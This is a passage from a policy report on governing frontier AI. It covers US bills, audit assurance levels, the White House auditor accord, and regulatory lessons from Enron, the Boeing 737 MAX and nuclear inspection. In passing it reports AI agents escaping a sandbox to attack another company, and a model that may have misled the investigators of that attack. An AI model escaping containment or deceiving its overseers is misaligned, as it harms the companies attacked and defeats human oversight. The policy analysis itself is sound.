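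None of the July definitions puts a number on how likely the harm must be. The Secretary would have to persuade a hearing officer that a risk was "foreseeable" and "material", which could mean one chance in ten or one in a thousand. For example, the attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, but an official could argue that agents able to escape a sandbox and break into another company might next do damage on the required scale. The developer's lawyers would argue that this was speculation.

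FRONTIER's everyday standard has a different weakness. It counts a developer's protections as "acceptable" if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance of contributing to 1,000 deaths. US agencies often value preventing one death at around $13 million, so the expected loss is 0.01 × 1,000 × $13 million, or $130 million. A popular model could easily be worth more than that to its users and so pass the test, although few people would accept a new power station with the same risk.

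SAFE, which Hashim and colleagues consider the strongest of the three, avoids much of this by having the government set standards that a model must meet. It would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before staff or customers use them, whereas MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on independent verification organisations. It would also let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models gain abilities and require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. That goes beyond all seven powers in the table above, because it applies to a company's research programme rather than to a finished model.

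Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) adds that SAFE would include civil penalties. MONITOR is simpler. In September, Schiff had praised the idea of "truly independent monitors" inside companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026), but his bill relies mainly on a licence. Hashim and colleagues see it as formalising what the Trump administration already does.

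Start dates may matter as much as powers. Under SAFE, the Secretary could order an emergency halt almost immediately, but most other measures would begin after 18 months, or in October 2028 if Congress passed the bill in April 2027. FRONTIER's July text set somewhat earlier dates, with the main regulations due within 180 days and the first compliance audits generally after a year. All of these bills also have to be reintroduced in January, because bills lapse when a new Congress begins.

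#### Anthropic's draft

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes the narrowest trigger of the four. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found an imminent risk of this kind would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which could then ask a court to act.

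Most of the criticism concerns the court. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the judge would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the campaign group Encode points out that the draft did not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. He also thinks the draft would probably make dangerous models harder to block than they are under existing law, because it would stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models on grounds of catastrophic risk.

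Going to court is defensible in itself. Anthropic had just seen officials shut off two of its models without involving a judge, and American judges can issue temporary orders within hours in urgent cases. The one-sided list of harms is harder to defend, as is the department's lack of power to set standards for evaluators or models. Hashim, a severe critic of the draft, still prefers its provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research to FRONTIER's.

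Anthropic told Politico that its draft bill contained "sensible policies". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the company promised changes after the criticism. Its head of federal affairs said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough".

#### State laws

Opinion on whether federal law should override state AI laws has shifted quickly. FRONTIER's July text would have overridden the closely related laws in California, New York and Illinois. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies, a power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws. None of the three December proposals would override stronger state laws.

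California may act before Congress does. In November a report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended giving the state the power to order emergency shutdowns and to cap the use of AI to improve AI. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on the recommendations from January.

### When American inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches, so an inspector who wants to enter an AI company normally needs its consent or a warrant. The warrant is easier to get than one in a criminal case. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors needed warrants, but that they could get one without suspecting the business of wrongdoing if they showed that a neutral inspection plan had selected it.

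The Court makes an exception to the warrant requirement for closely regulated industries. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), police searched a Brooklyn junkyard for stolen car parts without a warrant, under a state law on vehicle dismantlers. The Court upheld the search and set conditions for warrantless inspections. The government must have a substantial interest in regulating the industry, and inspecting without a warrant must be necessary to make the regulation work. The statute must also be an adequate substitute for a warrant, which means it must make clear to owners that inspections will happen and limit their time, place and scope.

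*Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) showed how narrow the exception is. A city ordinance made it a crime for hotel owners to refuse to show police their guest registers on the spot. The Court struck it down five to four because owners had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the demand before they faced punishment. The majority noted that the Court had recognised only four closely regulated industries: alcohol sales, gun dealing, mining and junkyards. Hotels did not qualify, although cities had licensed and taxed them for generations.

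AI developers would probably not qualify today either, since federal law hardly regulates them. That would be harder to argue if Congress passed something like MONITOR. The majority in *Patel* stressed that running a hotel poses no clear and significant risk to public welfare, and a court could well decide that training models able to help with biological weapons does. But Congress would be unwise to write a law that works only if the Court adds AI to its list of closely regulated industries.

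The problem can be avoided for nearly everything a unit does. An agency can demand documents through an administrative subpoena, which courts readily enforce if the request is relevant and reasonably specific. The company can object before it faces a penalty, a protection the hotel owners lacked. A demand for access to a model could work the same way. If the unit needs surprise, for example because staff might delete logs, it can ask a judge for a warrant without telling the company.

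Laws that provide for permanent inspectors need more careful drafting. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at American nuclear power plants, but the operators accept inspection as a condition of their licences. SAFE's embedded evaluators would have a stronger legal basis if the law defined which rooms, systems and records they could see, and gave the company a quick way to dispute requests for anything else.

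### Objections to stronger powers

Audits and tests take money and staff time, which a small company could struggle to provide. FRONTIER's July text included thresholds to limit this burden. Its rules covered only models trained using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Only developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years had to pay for continuous outside assessment. Even if that assessment cost $50 million over the same period, it would be 0.5 per cent of the $10 billion minimum. Delay is a more serious problem, because a developer can lose its lead over a rival by waiting a month. Fixed deadlines for the unit's decisions would limit this.

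**Competition.** A rule that applies to every large developer does not favour one over another, and exempting small companies makes the rule less likely to protect incumbents. Foreign rivals are a harder case because American officials can bar a company from the US market but cannot test a Chinese model before its developer posts the weights online. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so a long American delay could use up much of that lead. This is a good reason to keep tests quick and emergency orders short, but a weak reason not to test at all. Testing domestic models also gives the government more warning of what foreign models will soon be able to do.

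Size-based thresholds can also miss dangerous models. The July text let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. As training becomes more efficient, a cheaper model may gain the abilities that worried Congress in an expensive one, and the regulator would need a new law before it could oversee that model.

An official who can stop a model can also punish a company for its politics or help a rival. This fear became more concrete in June, when the government used powers it already had. Hashim calls the executive branch "capricious" and reads Anthropic's draft as the work of a company trying to protect itself. But refusing to pass an AI law does not remove the danger, because it leaves those existing powers in place. FRONTIER's July text would have narrowed them by making the new emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent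 catastrophic risk. It also required the Secretary to send each order to Congress.

Two weaknesses remained. A department could still cite another reason, such as keeping technology from foreigners. The Secretary, a political appointee, had to consult the new Under Secretary for AI Security but could ignore the advice. Requiring the unit's technical head to agree in writing that the danger exists would make a purely political order harder to issue, but only if the Secretary could not dismiss the technical head for refusing.

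**Trade secrets.** A unit with strong powers would hold material that rivals and foreign spies would want. American law makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that the government may owe a company compensation for disclosing secrets it had promised to protect. FRONTIER's July text added exemptions from freedom of information requests and let companies remove trade secrets from published reports. Companies had to explain each type of removal, and the Under Secretary could check the full version if another official thought a company had removed too much.

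These rules protect against deliberate disclosure better than against theft. The July text also let state attorneys general sign up to receive assessment reports, and every extra copy is another that could be stolen. A unit can reduce the risk by reading the most sensitive files on the developer's machines and taking away only its notes and results. It should demand a copy of the weights only if a test must run on the unit's own machines.

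## Should the state do the testing itself or supervise private auditors?

A government needs its own testers for work that depends on classified knowledge. For most other work, it is better off licensing and inspecting private auditors, because there are too few specialists for any one government to employ enough of them. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the organisations dedicated to safety testing of frontier AI, including government institutes, probably had only a few hundred full-time staff between them. The United States is trying a looser arrangement in which six companies pick their own auditors.

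### Three arrangements

Government testers can hold secrets about weapons and espionage, and they do not depend on a developer for their next contract. Some could work inside the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, where they would hear about problems that nobody has written down. But they can still face political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at CAISSI, the American testing center, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. A tester in that position may find it hard to publish a result that embarrasses the president.

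**Licensed auditors** are private firms that the state approves, inspects and can ban. The MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would use them. A firm can pay more than a civil service, hire faster, and put lawyers, biologists and penetration testers on the same job. The state needs only enough experts to check the work, as British regulators do with private firms that test banks. Secrecy is a weakness because few private auditors will have access to classified material, and a firm that audits two rivals may carry knowledge from one to the other.

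**Company-chosen auditors** can start immediately, and a developer may show more to people it has picked. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from the non-profit evaluator METR had begun to receive "employee-like access" and would publish its risk assessments. This improves access, but no law would stop Anthropic from withdrawing it after a harsh report.

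### What *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes

Brundage and colleagues have written the most detailed plan for licensed auditors. The auditors would cover four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot. For each, they would verify the company's claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

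The auditors would look at models, computing hardware and management together, because an accurate finding about one part can be misleading about the whole. A company may show auditors its safest model while running a riskier one internally, or relax a filter a week after the audit. Two components that are safe separately may be dangerous together. A company may also defend its public product well but guard its model weights poorly.

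The paper grades audits by AI Assurance Level (AAL), which expresses how far a reader can rely on the result.

| Level | Time and access | What it could catch | What it could miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, plus some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; basic failures of safeguards | Anything the company hides; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
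| AAL-2 | Months; some model internals, decision records and staff interviews | Carelessness; selective use of favourable results | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years; full access to all models, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion or tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
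| AAL-4 | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections and tamper-evident records | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has foreseen | Several million dollars a year |

These costs are loose estimates, but even the highest are small for a company that spends billions on AI. Technique and staff limit audits more than money does. The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. It estimates that, with heavy investment, AAL-3 could be reached in early 2027 at the earliest and AAL-4 in late 2027.

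Labelling audits this way would stop a company from presenting a three-week test as proof of its honesty. At AAL-1 the auditor largely trusts the company's statements, and even at AAL-2 the auditor assumes that nobody is actively deceiving the audit team. Auditors would also state the conditions each finding depends on, and the finding would lapse when those conditions change, for example when the company replaces a safety filter.

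To protect independence, the paper would bar lead auditors from directly holding shares in the company they examine and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Auditors' pay could not depend on the result. Audit firms would keep auditing separate from consulting, and people moving between auditors and developers would observe a cooling-off period. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a lenient auditor. If a company refused access without a good reason, the auditor would draw an adverse conclusion. From AAL-3 upwards, someone other than the company would have to pay for the audit.

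One of these protections, a limit on the share of an auditor's fees that comes from one client, may be hard to apply to AI. Other professions often treat a client that supplies more than 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees as a threat to the firm's independence. A specialist firm that audited all six companies in the White House accord for equal fees, and had no other work, would get nearly 17 per cent of its income from each. Brundage and colleagues accept that AI may need a higher limit. The alternative is to use large firms with many other clients, but those firms often have consulting businesses that developers might also hire.

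### The White House accord

The accord that President Trump and six companies signed on 29 September 2026 has four layers of control. According to Mascellino, a company should monitor its models during training and use, and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An external auditor or evaluator should assess the controls. An independent committee of the board should receive the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes the problems. The accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

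*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies agreed with the administration on 3 December. By 31 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will each form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. There is no deadline for auditors to finish any work, and no penalty for companies that miss theirs.

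The companies will hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, which is odd because an audit needs a standard to check against. The auditor's job is also unclear. Under the September text, the auditor assesses whether a company's controls work. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that the auditor is to "monitor model safety". An auditor could do that by testing a model every month without ever opening the company's security records.

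Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, notes that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's safeguards and then give a favourable opinion of them. Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI audits, so she would gain from stricter qualifications, but the criticism is right. A signatory would keep its promise whether it hired a firm on 31 December for a short AAL-1 review of a single product or gave a team access to every system for years.

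The accord still has some value because it puts the board in direct contact with the auditor, which makes it harder for a manager to hide a bad report, and because outsiders can ask each company on 1 January whom it has hired. A unit could add much more by publishing a standard scope for the first audits that states the minimum access an auditor needs and sets a date for a public summary.

### Accounting after Enron

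American companies used to choose their own financial auditors, who had little outside supervision. That changed after the energy company Enron, which had hidden its debts, collapsed in December 2001. In the previous year, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audit, gave independent directors the job of hiring auditors, and created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect them. Companies still pay their own auditors, so accounting offers long experience with licensing and inspecting auditors who are paid by the companies they audit.

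The inspectors have kept finding bad audits. Every year they visit firms that audit more than 100 public companies, and they visit smaller firms every three years. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*, they found serious deficiencies in 12 per cent of the audits they inspected at the four largest firms in 2020, and in 26 per cent in 2022 and 2023. Across all firms, the figure was 46 per cent in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Such a deficiency means the auditor signed an opinion without enough evidence. It does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong, as PCAOB (2026) cautions in its report on Deloitte. Inspectors do not choose audits purely at random, so these rates do not describe all audits.

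Ho and Flook (2026), in *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results*, report that the deficiency rate at the four largest firms then fell from 20 per cent in 2024 to 8 per cent in 2025. Deloitte had three deficient audits out of 64. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calls the acceleration surprising, because one would expect progress to slow as the rate approached zero.

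The published rates cannot show whether auditors got better or inspectors became more lenient. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from a body that represents the profession, takes the fall as a sign of meaningful progress. But the regulator was changing at the same time. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026) reports that the board's chair was forced out in July 2025, that disciplinary actions fell to 37 for the year, and that penalties halved to about $17.6 million. Ellis (2026) adds that the board's budget shrank. Even so, inspectors faulted 66 per cent of the brokerage audits they examined in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

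An AI unit could guard against this doubt by having a second team repeat a random sample of audits with the same access. If the two teams often disagreed while the official failure rate fell, the inspectors would probably be missing something. The unit should also publish more than the accounting regulator can. PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG that American law keeps criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm deals with them within 12 months. That gives firms a reason to fix problems quietly, but an AI developer could release several models in that time, relying on a weak auditor's opinion.

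### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets manufacturers' employees do many of the checks required to approve an aircraft. These employees act for the government but stay on the company's payroll. At Boeing, a few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 of them. The FAA delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing at first. By November 2016, a few months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

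The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down in response to a single sensor. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development, and key FAA engineers did not know. After faulty sensor readings, the software contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. A congressional inquiry later obtained an internal Boeing survey from 2016 in which 39 per cent of the employees doing checks on the government's behalf said they had perceived undue pressure.

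Delegation alone does not explain the crashes. The FAA had delegated checks for decades while flying became very safe, and it could not have hired enough engineers to do them all itself. But the FAA's kind of delegation is weaker than any of the three arrangements for AI, because the checker works for the company being checked. The closest equivalent in the accord is the internal team in the second layer, and a government should not count that team's conclusions as independent evidence.

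Boeing changed a system after officials had formed a view of it, and an AI developer can do the same by adding a line of instructions or a new tool. Licensed auditors therefore need a contractual right to be told about such changes before they take effect. A government unit that left all its testing to private firms would also gradually lose the skill to notice when those firms were wrong. One reason for the unit to run some tests itself is to keep that skill.

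### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed its own inspectors at power plants since the late 1970s, normally at least two at each site. They can walk into the control room, read the maintenance records and attend the plant's meetings without an appointment. The commission reassigns them within seven years so that they do not become too close to the people they inspect.

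Even so, inspectors who work for the state rather than the company can miss problems, and their agency can yield to concern about the company's costs. At the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio in 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor vessel's lid, leaving a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The leak had gone on for years, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had its own inspectors at the plant. The commission's staff had wanted to shut the plant for inspection by the end of 2001, but the commission let it run until February. Its inspector general concluded that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced that decision.

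Placing two residents at each of the six accord companies would take only 12 people, plus replacements. They could not test every model, but they could tell the unit what to test and when. At OpenAI, a resident might have asked why a test run continued after the monitoring alert of 27 June. The job would be harder than at a reactor, because a reactor's design seldom changes. AI residents would therefore need to read code and training records, and would probably have to rotate sooner.

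### Who picks and pays the auditor

The best evidence on how to pay auditors comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, which the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran with the state's regulator. Some factories continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For others, the regulator assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had a second team recheck some of their readings. Auditors under the new system were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the gain came from payment alone. The results may also not carry over to AI audits, because measuring smoke is much simpler than judging a frontier model.

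Brundage and colleagues list other possible payers, including insurers, business customers and an industry levy, but recommend none until there is more research. Insurers have a good reason to want accurate results, since they pay for mistakes, but some currently exclude AI risks. A levy looks more practical. If each of the six accord companies paid $5 million a year, the resulting $30 million could fund AAL-3 audits of all six, on the paper's rough figures. The unit would assign the auditors and set the fees, and a developer could object to a firm only for a stated conflict of interest.

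Auditors can depend on developers for computing as well as fees. METR takes no funding from frontier developers, but its investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reports that the team spent six days on the work and used GPT-5.6 Sol to read more than 70,000 messages exchanged by about 1,200 agents. A version of that model had taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that the model had misled them. A levy should therefore cover computing as well as salaries, and auditors should use another developer's model to read the evidence where they can.

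Personal ties are harder to remove. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the attack is married to Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who has since joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. METR said he joined after the investigation ended. An Anthropic employee also recently moved to METR. Neither fact shows that anyone softened a finding, but some White House officials and AI executives already regard the existing evaluators as too close to the companies. A long ban on such moves would exclude many of the people who understand the systems. Brundage and colleagues suggest a sensible compromise that would let a developer's recent employees advise on narrow technical questions but not lead the audit.

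### Rotation and liability

American law requires the lead partner on a company's audit to hand over to another partner after five years. The European Union generally requires listed companies to change audit firms after ten years, with some extensions. The PCAOB considered a similar rule in 2011 but dropped it after strong opposition. A new firm brings a fresh view and has no earlier opinions to defend, but it needs time to learn how the company works.

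Few firms can audit AI systems well, so requiring developers to change audit firms could leave them choosing between a weak auditor and their previous one. It would be easier to rotate the lead auditor every two or three years and have a second firm repeat part of the work each year. The knowledge lost would matter less than in accounting, because most models from two years earlier would be out of use.

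Liability gives an auditor a reason to be careful, but an AI incident could cost far more than any auditor can pay. Damage of $1 billion, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act's July text, is a thousand times the low-end fee for an AAL-2 audit. Brundage and colleagues warn that audit firms may therefore refuse the riskiest clients, and they propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. Capping damages at a multiple of the fee, except in cases of fraud or recklessness, would keep some of the deterrent.

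The threat of losing a licence is also weaker if only three or four firms can audit a frontier developer, because a regulator will hesitate to ban one. Arthur Andersen collapsed after prosecutors charged it over Enron in 2002, leaving four large accounting firms worldwide instead of five. The regulator therefore needs smaller penalties, such as fines, a ban on named individuals or a period in which another firm must countersign every report.

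### Accreditation in California and Britain

California is the furthest along in licensing AI auditors. CIO Dive reports that Governor Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence and transparency. The state must begin certifying the verification organisations by 1 January 2028. The accord companies will have had external auditors for a year by the time the first certificates are due, so the standards may largely follow the practices of those early audits.

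*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and others, examines California's main frontier AI law, SB 53. Under the law, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and public bodies have a role in verifying it. This suits a field in which companies hold most of the expertise, but only if somebody is able to verify what they disclose. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its system of evaluation and assessment. The field is small enough that one of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office that receives incident reports under SB 53, and one of its advisers has gone to OpenAI.

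The EU's code of practice asks developers to get independent outside evaluations, but only if they can find qualified assessors. Without an official list of who qualifies, a developer has some room to say that it could not find any.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want UK AISI to help build a British market for AI assurance. The institute would develop Inspect into a standard tool for the industry and help government buyers set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, the national body that checks testing laboratories and certifiers, would then certify the firms that met those requirements. The government has set aside £11 million for new assurance technology and estimates that, with the right support, the sector could be worth nearly £20 billion a year by 2030. That forecast covers all AI assurance, most of which has little to do with frontier models.

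The proposal divides the work well. A firm whose skills an outside body had checked could buy the right to test hospital or power-grid software, and public contracts would give it income that did not come from AI developers. But UK AISI would need a wider mandate and would have to avoid favouring firms that use its software. An accredited British firm would also still need an American developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

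## Where should a unit sit, who should staff it, and what does it cost?

A unit works best when it sits inside a technical agency, has its own statute and borrows specialists from the intelligence services, while another body holds the power to fine a company or block its model. Testing alone costs roughly $60 million to $155 million a year. CAISI has a suitable host in NIST, but it has no statute, no permanent director and only about $10 million in funding.

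### Four possible homes

| Home | Access to secrets | Companies' trust | Openness | Protection from ministers and industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standards agency (CAISI, in NIST) | Borrowed from other agencies | High, unless its department also punishes companies | High by habit | Weak without a statute; needs companies' goodwill |
| Intelligence agency (NSA) | Best | Mixed: it keeps secrets well but may use what it learns | Lowest | Fairly strong against industry; little outside scrutiny |
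| Ministry (UK AISI, in DSIT) | Good, if ministers ask for it | High while testing is voluntary | Depends on the minister | Weakest, especially if the ministry also promotes the industry |
| Independent regulator | Needs clearances and agreements | Lowest, because disclosures can become evidence | High, because it has to give reasons | Strongest, but not complete |

NIST does not fine anyone, so a company can show it a weakness without handing evidence to an enforcer. Three months after the Commerce Department announced its AI institute, more than 280 companies, universities and other groups had joined the institute's consortium, according to Brookings. But Egan and colleagues relay a report that lawyers advised one frontier developer not to work with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, because of possible liability and regulation. Lawyers have had more reason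 to give such advice since June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced two of Anthropic's models off the market.

The NSA already holds many of the secrets that CAISI has to borrow. But it also breaks into foreign networks, so it may prefer to keep a hacking method it learns from a model secret rather than tell the developer. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, shows that a spy agency can run an open public service. But its public work is mostly advice, and the results of classified tests are harder to discuss openly.

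A ministry is the fastest host to act but also the fastest to change direction. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, counts two changes of mandate in UK AISI's first 15 months and notes that nothing would replace the institute if it lost political support.

A regulator can add accountability and the power to correct mistakes. One analyst, Rost, rates the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) strong on both, although it sits inside a government department and is not fully independent. The FDA publishes summaries of its decisions, holds public advisory meetings and can recall a device. By early 2025 it had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI, but unlike a frontier model, most of these do a single narrow job that a reviewer can assess. The FDA has also lost about 15 per cent of its workforce, so a regulator with strong legal powers may still lack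 the staff to use them.

The best compromise is to put testing and enforcement in separate bodies. Testers in a technical agency would deal with developers day to day and refer a case to the regulator only if a developer refused access or left a serious fault unfixed. Companies would still be a little guarded, since any tester could refer them, but they would not be talking to the official who sets the fine.

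### When the NSA sets the standard and judges the result

Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA helps set the classified benchmark for hacking ability, and its director decides which models meet it. In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists objected that this concentrates authority in one office and leaves no outside expert to catch a mistake. The Federation slightly overstates the director's control, because the Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the benchmark, but the director alone makes the final decision.

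The way OpenAI counted refusals decided whether GPT-6 Astra beat the expert benchmark on biological weapons, and the NSA has to make similar choices when it scores hacking tests. If the same office picks the scoring rule and announces the result, nobody else will know how close the decision was, and a mistake could easily go unnoticed.

The Federation's remedy is outside assessment by federally funded research and development centers, which are non-profit or university-run laboratories that work for the government under long-term agreements. The Federation names four candidates, including MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. They have secure buildings and cleared staff, and their agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money. The Defense Department would choose the assessors, and cleared federal agencies would keep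 the final decision. The proposal is modelled on FedRAMP, the programme through which cloud services get security approval for government use.

This would make the assessors independent of industry but much less independent of the NSA, which is part of the Defense Department. The NSA sponsors another of the four, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that center should not check the NSA's work. A center sponsored by the Energy Department would be a better choice, and several of the department's laboratories already handle nuclear secrets.

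The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would take time and money but calls the cost manageable because the centers already have contracts and facilities. It does not estimate the delay. A two-week outside review would take almost half of the government's 30 days with a model. FedRAMP approvals have often taken many months, and a review that slow would not fit. The assessor could avoid most of the delay by examining the benchmark before any model arrives, then rechecking a sample of the NSA's decisions during the agency's own review.

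### Changes of name, remit and leadership

The American center has had three names in three years. A House bill would give it a fourth, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which would restore the initials CAISI. Renaming a unit does little harm by itself, but changing what it covers can end a line of work, as when British ministers dropped bias from UK AISI's remit.

Changes of leadership have been more disruptive. CAISI lost two directors between April and July 2026. Chris Fall resigned after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head while keeping his existing job (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In April, according to a report relayed by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to co-manage the center: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.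 The three senior officials due to move to the White House would report to them.

ABC News reports an argument that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. Critics fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Cairncross's office also made the September request that kept new American models from UK AISI. That request may have been a reasonable way to protect American networks, but it was a decision about national advantage. Someone who makes such decisions should not also manage the people who report what a model can do.

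A unit can advise the president directly without being part of the White House. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a 2025 proposal for an enlarged CAISI, would keep the center in the Commerce Department and make its director the principal adviser on AI risks to the president and the National Security Council. The director could put warnings into the president's daily intelligence briefing and call emergency meetings of senior security officials. If this arrangement were written into law, the center would have direct access to the president regardless of who was in favour at the White House.

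A statute would also make the center harder to close. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a unanimous committee vote in June for Jay Obernolte's bill to put the center into law. That bill will also lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. A stronger version would give the director a fixed term, require the president to state a reason for any dismissal, and require the center to publish its findings, or at least a summary, without another office's approval. These measures would not give complete protection, since President Trump removed a member of the National Transportation Safety Board even though its members have fixed terms.

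### Who checks the unit

A legislature can question a unit's director and cut its budget, but it can ask only about problems it has heard of. Members of Congress began asking about CAISI's public reports only after the reports had stopped. Rost points out that nobody in Britain has to tell Parliament when a developer refuses to give UK AISI access, and that the White House's request in September became public through a news report. Ministers could fix this by requiring the institute to notify a parliamentary committee within a few days of any refusal, in confidence if necessary.

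Auditors can examine information the unit would not volunteer. The Commerce Department's inspector general, its internal watchdog, could examine CAISI now. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* cites a long-standing rule that agencies must give inspectors general full access to documents and data. The Federation's blueprint adds a GAO review after three years and a separate study by the National Academies, which advise the government on science. This division makes sense because GAO is good at assessing whether money was well spent but less suited to judging a virology test. But three years is too long to wait for the first review. GAO could check a few completed evaluations every year to see whether the unit kept its records, reported its findings and followed up on fixes.

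Courts play a smaller part because a test result doesn't order anyone to do anything, so a judge usually has nothing to overturn. A developer that objected to the NSA's label under a voluntary scheme would probably struggle to show that it had lost a legal right, and much of the evidence would be classified. Courts matter more once a finding leads to an order or a fine.

Publishing methods lets outsiders check the unit's work without asking permission. A university that doubts a result from UK AISI can run the institute's public tests itself, because its Inspect software is open source. Rost counts this as a partial safeguard, since the tools would remain available if a minister closed the institute. Classified tests can't be checked this way, so they need outside assessors with security clearance.

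### The skills a unit needs

In November 2025, Egan and colleagues estimated the cost of a CAISI with 100 staff. Their plan has 35 specialists in particular threats, including ten in cybersecurity and ten in biology. Another 20 staff would be AI scientists who design and run evaluations. Ten people would handle information security, and ten would deal with companies, other agencies and foreign governments. The rest would cover leadership, law, operations and other work.

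The balance of specialists is debatable, since ten would look for Chinese Communist Party influence in models, as many as would work on biological weapons. That reflects the tasks the White House gave CAISI in 2025, but a biased answer about Chinese history does much less damage than working instructions for making a pathogen. A unit free to set its own priorities would move some of those ten posts to other work.

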